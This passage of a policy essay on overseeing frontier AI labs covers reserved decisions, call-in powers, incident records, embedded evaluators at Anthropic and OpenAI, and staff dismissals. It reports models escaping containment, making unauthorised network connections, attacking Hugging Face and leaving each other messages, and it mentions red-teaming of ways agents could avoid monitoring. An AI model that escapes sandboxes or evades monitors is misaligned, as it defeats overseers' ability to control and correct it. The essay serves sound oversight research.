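An overseer could reduce the staff's hidden discretion by specifying more of the test in the policy. Instead of only setting a 1% limit, the remit could require the company to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, using varied tasks that the model has not seen and the strongest methods available to a well-funded attacker. Anyone with the test records could then check whether the company had complied.

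Precise measures go out of date, however. Astra got every question right on one benchmark, so the benchmark couldn't measure how much better the next model was. OpenAI now wants the industry to base capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from tests on its own private code, so outsiders can't verify them, as the Greek technology site InfoCom reported in December 2026.

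The remit should therefore fix the acceptable rate, the confidence required and who bears the burden of proof, because these last, while staff can replace the tests as models improve. Such a remit would have helped with Astra's rating, but not on 27 June, when the responders weren't measuring anything.

### Moving named decisions up

The overseer could also reserve a short list of technical decisions, whatever the four tests suggest about them. The cases point to these:

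- changing a capability threshold or the level of confidence it requires
- testing dangerous abilities with safeguards or monitoring switched off
- restarting work after a model has escaped its containment
- accepting a safety case that depends on a single barrier.

OpenAI already sends the SSC material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework "for oversight", not for approval. The other three decisions happen well before a release, at the stage where the committee's powers are least clear. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue for looking this far back in general, because by the time a company decides on a release, it may have taken hundreds of decisions that made the release inevitable, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

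With a list of reserved decisions, staff know when to ask, and the overseer can't claim later that one of those decisions was somebody else's. But whoever writes the list has to foresee the danger. Before May 2026, for example, few people would have thought to include agents starting to leave each other messages.

### Calling decisions in

A call-in power lets an overseer take over a decision that normally belongs to someone else, which allows it to deal with unforeseen cases. In English planning law, a minister can call in an application that a local council would otherwise decide. Ministers do this sparingly, and an inspector usually holds an inquiry before the minister rules. The OpenAI board's power to reverse leadership's decisions is similar.

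An overseer can call in only what it knows about. Nobody outside the responders' circle could have called in the advice of 27 June without knowing that the responders had given it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record for every consequential decision, written before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided and whether the decision could still be undone. An overseer could read these records each week and pick out the worrying decisions. Recording names would also make it harder for a company to describe a foreseeable accident as nobody's choice.

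An unlimited call-in power would invite the private pressure that ministers used on the nationalised industries. A chief executive who knows that the overseer can call in any decision will start asking informally what the overseer would like. Applying the deadline and written reasons from the consent clause for releases would help, as would publishing the number of call-ins each year. The overseer should only be able to stop a step or send it back for more evidence, so that it can't design the safeguards itself. Activity called in on safety grounds should stay paused during the review, except for emergency work that reduces the danger.

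### When oversight becomes management

A serious objection is that an overseer who sets the number of trials, approves restarts and calls in whatever looks worrying is running the laboratory. If the SSC had approved the restart on 7 July, OpenAI's engineers could have said afterwards that the committee had cleared it, and the committee would have been investigating its own mistake. Staff who expect someone above them to catch errors may also check less carefully. An owner who directs technical work in detail takes on more of the legal risk when it goes wrong.

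A part-time committee would also have too many decisions to make. If it could study one serious technical decision a week, it would get through about 50 a year. California cites 80 or more losses of control. If each had led to a stop and a restart, reviewing the restarts alone would have taken the committee more than a year and a half.

The objection applies more strongly to routinely calling in decisions than to setting rules in advance. An overseer can decide in one meeting, with no knowledge of hacking, that the company must prove a model safe rather than wait for someone to prove it dangerous. Engineers are still free to choose how to prove it. A short list of reserved decisions takes more time, but the overseer can keep it manageable by reserving only decisions to restart after a serious escape.

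Someone must still decide which escapes are serious, and if the company's staff do it alone, they control what the overseer sees. The overseer should write the definition of a serious escape and examine a random sample of the incidents that staff class as minor. Even a small sample is useful. If staff had misclassified one in ten of these incidents, 30 random checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error.

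## Information, expertise and independent evaluators

An overseer who samples a developer's incident records has to be able to understand them, which is hard when the developer holds nearly all the evidence and employs most of the people who could explain it. But the overseer doesn't need to know everything the engineers know. If a model has escaped its sandbox and staff want to restart the tests, the overseer needs to know that it escaped, what staff think will prevent a repeat, how confident they are, and whether any of them disagree, but not the details of how it got out. Doubt and disagreement are the easiest of these to lose as reports pass through management to the overseer.

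### Reports, meetings, notices and staff

Routine reports take little effort to produce and let an overseer compare one year with the next, but the company chooses what goes into them. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below a doubling, judged that estimate more likely too high than too low, and said the true figure might plausibly be more than double. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public statement was defensible, but it made a close and uncertain judgment look settled. A trust or foundation overseeing a developer should receive the version that includes the company's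 doubts.

An observer at board meetings, such as Zico Kolter at OpenAI, can hear what worries the directors and read the same papers, but attending doesn't reveal what never reached the board. For example, the Post Office's chairman kept a barrister's review of Horizon from his fellow directors, so an observer at their meetings would not have seen it.

Incident notices are faster, but someone has to recognise the incident first. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised internet traffic about two months before they understood it, so a duty to report "serious" incidents would probably not have led them to report it during that time.

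An overseer with its own technical staff can ask better questions. The staff might notice that a test that found no problems had only 20 trials, or that this year's report omits a test included in last year's. They still depend on what the company shows them, which is why much of the effort in autumn 2026 went into placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The evaluators see this unpublished material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

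CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but that the company says it will generally try to share them when they really matter. The team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

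METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without permission. Anthropic can insist on cuts in narrow categories fixed beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). For example, if METR objects to a cut in a passage about monitoring, Anthropic's trustees will know what missing evidence to request, and their agreement with the company lets them request it.

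Only METR has this level of access. Evaluators in a middle tier see less but can still publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic chooses its evaluators and pays some of them. It says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially, yet it is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason to want customers to trust the models. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic concedes pooled or government funding would be better.

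### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November offer much less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with an agreed scope. All four can publish, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay.

**Apollo Research** studies whether AI models deceive the people who build them. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is embarrassing, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*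 reports. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on the study's scope.

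Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its role is closer to contract work than to oversight, because it will help monitor and debug training runs mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests would catch deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff. Transluce can ask for more access during the project and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the SSC will get the unredacted findings.

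| Evaluator | What it sees | What the public may not see | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what internal risk teams see | Material in narrow, pre-agreed categories | The public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and approved staff | Confidential evidence, unconfirmed staff accounts | The public, in two reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from one training run | Confidential information | OpenAI and the public |
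| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Confidential information | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, OpenAI's tests and past transcripts | Confidential information, all results on internal-only models | The public, with a full version for the SSC |

The restriction on internal-only models is serious because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Under these terms, the public would not have learned of a problem with those models from a report, though the SSC would have.

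Critics say the agreements break Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which an overseer would most want to know. OpenAI replies that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The critics are right about the promise, but the pilots could still find something important.

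Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published on 5 October, although Anthropic says this does not describe all its talks. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic's position seems to have shifted within days, which suggests that evaluators with a good reputation can bargain. New firms have less leverage, and Anthropic still reserves the right to approve their reports.

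### Acting on a finding

None of these evaluators can stop a release or a training run, but they can persuade developers to make changes. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an AI agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring, based on three weeks of testing by two researchers. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as Astra. It was already expanding its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, so the report was only partly responsible for this change.

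If METR's team at Anthropic found, a week before a release, that a safeguard didn't work as the company claims, executives or the board could delay the release. The trustees could press the directors or start replacing them, but probably not within a week. At OpenAI, the SSC could halt the release itself. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee, but a six-week study of OpenAI's tests may not give the committee a reason to halt a release.

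Governments could act on a published finding only if they have suitable powers. California could sue if the finding showed that a developer had broken its own safety framework. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill, and the company's head of federal affairs says it aims to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, using an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him and attacks the draft as too weak, partly because it would override state laws.

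A special shareholder could get a similar result by contract. If an evaluator reported in writing that a safeguard had failed, the developer would have to send the shareholder a written answer before releasing the model. This would work without giving the evaluator a veto or requiring the shareholder to find the fault itself.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Evaluators and overseers also rely on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

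The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although dealing with METR was part of his job. thezvi notes that all three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. The researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

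The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, other employees will have noticed that three colleagues who worked with an outside evaluator lost their jobs, and they may now say less, including to the SSC.

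The November agreements could add to this caution. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk in any depth, so a worried engineer can't raise concerns with Apollo in confidence. Balesni has also said that, in the week he left, evaluators were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

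OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and an evaluator might take them to a competitor. A confidential channel from staff to the SSC would carry less of that risk, because the committee's members are directors of the Foundation and already see sensitive material. The company could agree that using the channel never counts as a breach of confidentiality. It could also promise to tell the committee, and show it the evidence, before dismissing anyone who had raised a safety concern or worked with an evaluator.

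The committee could check whether the stated reason for someone's departure was the real one, which neither the public nor the remaining staff can do. It should not decide who keeps their job, because that would repeat Michael Howard's mistake over the governor of Parkhurst prison.

### "Who Can Say No?"

In *Who Can Say No?*, published the same month, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that access alone doesn't give outsiders control. By their definition, control requires people who can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time to make a difference. They propose three measures.

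A written record of decisions would name the person responsible for each one, who could later be asked why they made it. The names of staff who objected would stay confidential so that junior employees could disagree safely, but the public summary would name anyone who overrode a warning. Any later review would judge whether a decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, not on how it turned out, because judging by outcomes would lead people to choose whatever was easiest to defend.

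The second measure is a supervisor inside each laboratory with independent funding and the authority to stop certain actions. These actions would include training runs above a set size, releases above a set level of capability, and letting AI agents work outside a sandbox. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors don't depend on the bank for their pay and can eventually order it to act, whereas an evaluator can only report.

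The third is a pair of published figures for each new model: how long it took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 45 days and the only review team needs 60 days to check each one. The first review ends 60 days after its model is ready, the second 75 days after, and the fourth 105. By then the developer has finished two more models, perhaps with the same undetected faults. The paper calls unresolved findings carried into the next model "review debt".

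The figures can't show that a model is safe, since a slow review may still be a bad one. A company could also start counting its building time late. The paper therefore treats the figures as a warning sign and recommends that each developer state in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next step.

The paper relies mostly on argument. It lists 50 older arrangements, from football referees to the two keys needed to launch a missile, but describes them as illustrations, not as evidence that the same methods would work for AI. Three of its four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions. Its best evidence is the two-month gap between the first signs of trouble at OpenAI and the audit that explained them. This gap shows that checking can lag dangerously in one laboratory, but not that publishing two figures would have shortened the delay.

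One of the paper's own examples counts against relying too heavily on a stop power. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The paper's most practical idea is a standard for judging claims of control. A company should name the responsible person, give a date and a measurable figure, and say whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop. Kolter's testimony that the SSC twice formally requested delays meets part of this standard because it gives a figure and shows the committee using its influence, but it includes no dates.

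### Too little information and too much

A holder who knows only what the company puts in its request will nearly always consent, because refusing takes a reason and the company has supplied none, so the veto becomes a formality. A holder who receives everything risks being drawn into operations. The Prison Service sent ministers about 12 documents every working day, and Howard was soon discussing individual governors. An overseer of an AI developer who reads every incident report will be tempted to suggest fixes, which also increases its legal risk.

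Reading more documents doesn't guarantee better oversight. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory, because they could spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. The same concern applies to a part-time committee.

Set reporting triggers can reduce the volume. They work best when they describe plain facts that a junior employee or a monitoring system can recognise, so that nobody has to decide first whether an incident is serious. A developer could notify the holder's staff within 24 hours whenever:

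- a model makes a network connection outside its approved environment
- staff test dangerous abilities with monitoring switched off
- a serious alert stays open longer than the company's own rules allow
- the company refuses an evaluator access or removes the main evidence for a finding
- the company suspends or dismisses someone who has raised a safety concern.

The first trigger would have caught the traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May. It would also produce many false alarms, so someone has to sort the notices before they reach the committee.

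A duty to give written reasons is even less burdensome. Sweden has a council of senior judges that comments publicly on proposed laws. It can't block a bill, but a government that ignores its advice has to do so openly. A developer could likewise be required to explain to the holder why it was going ahead despite an evaluator's warning. Lawyers might turn these explanations into boilerplate, and a holder without technical advice would struggle to recognize it.

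Both remedies therefore depend on a small permanent staff. Four or five people could read the notices, talk to evaluators and pick out the few questions that need the holder's attention. The holder should employ them directly instead of borrowing engineers from the developer. The staff could ask for evidence or refer a decision upwards, but not tell engineers how to repair a sandbox. A log of their questions would make it easier to see whether they had started managing the company.

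Cost is a poor reason not to hire advisers. Five advisers, each paid twice the base salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness, would cost $5.5 million a year, or about 1/36,000 of the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company.
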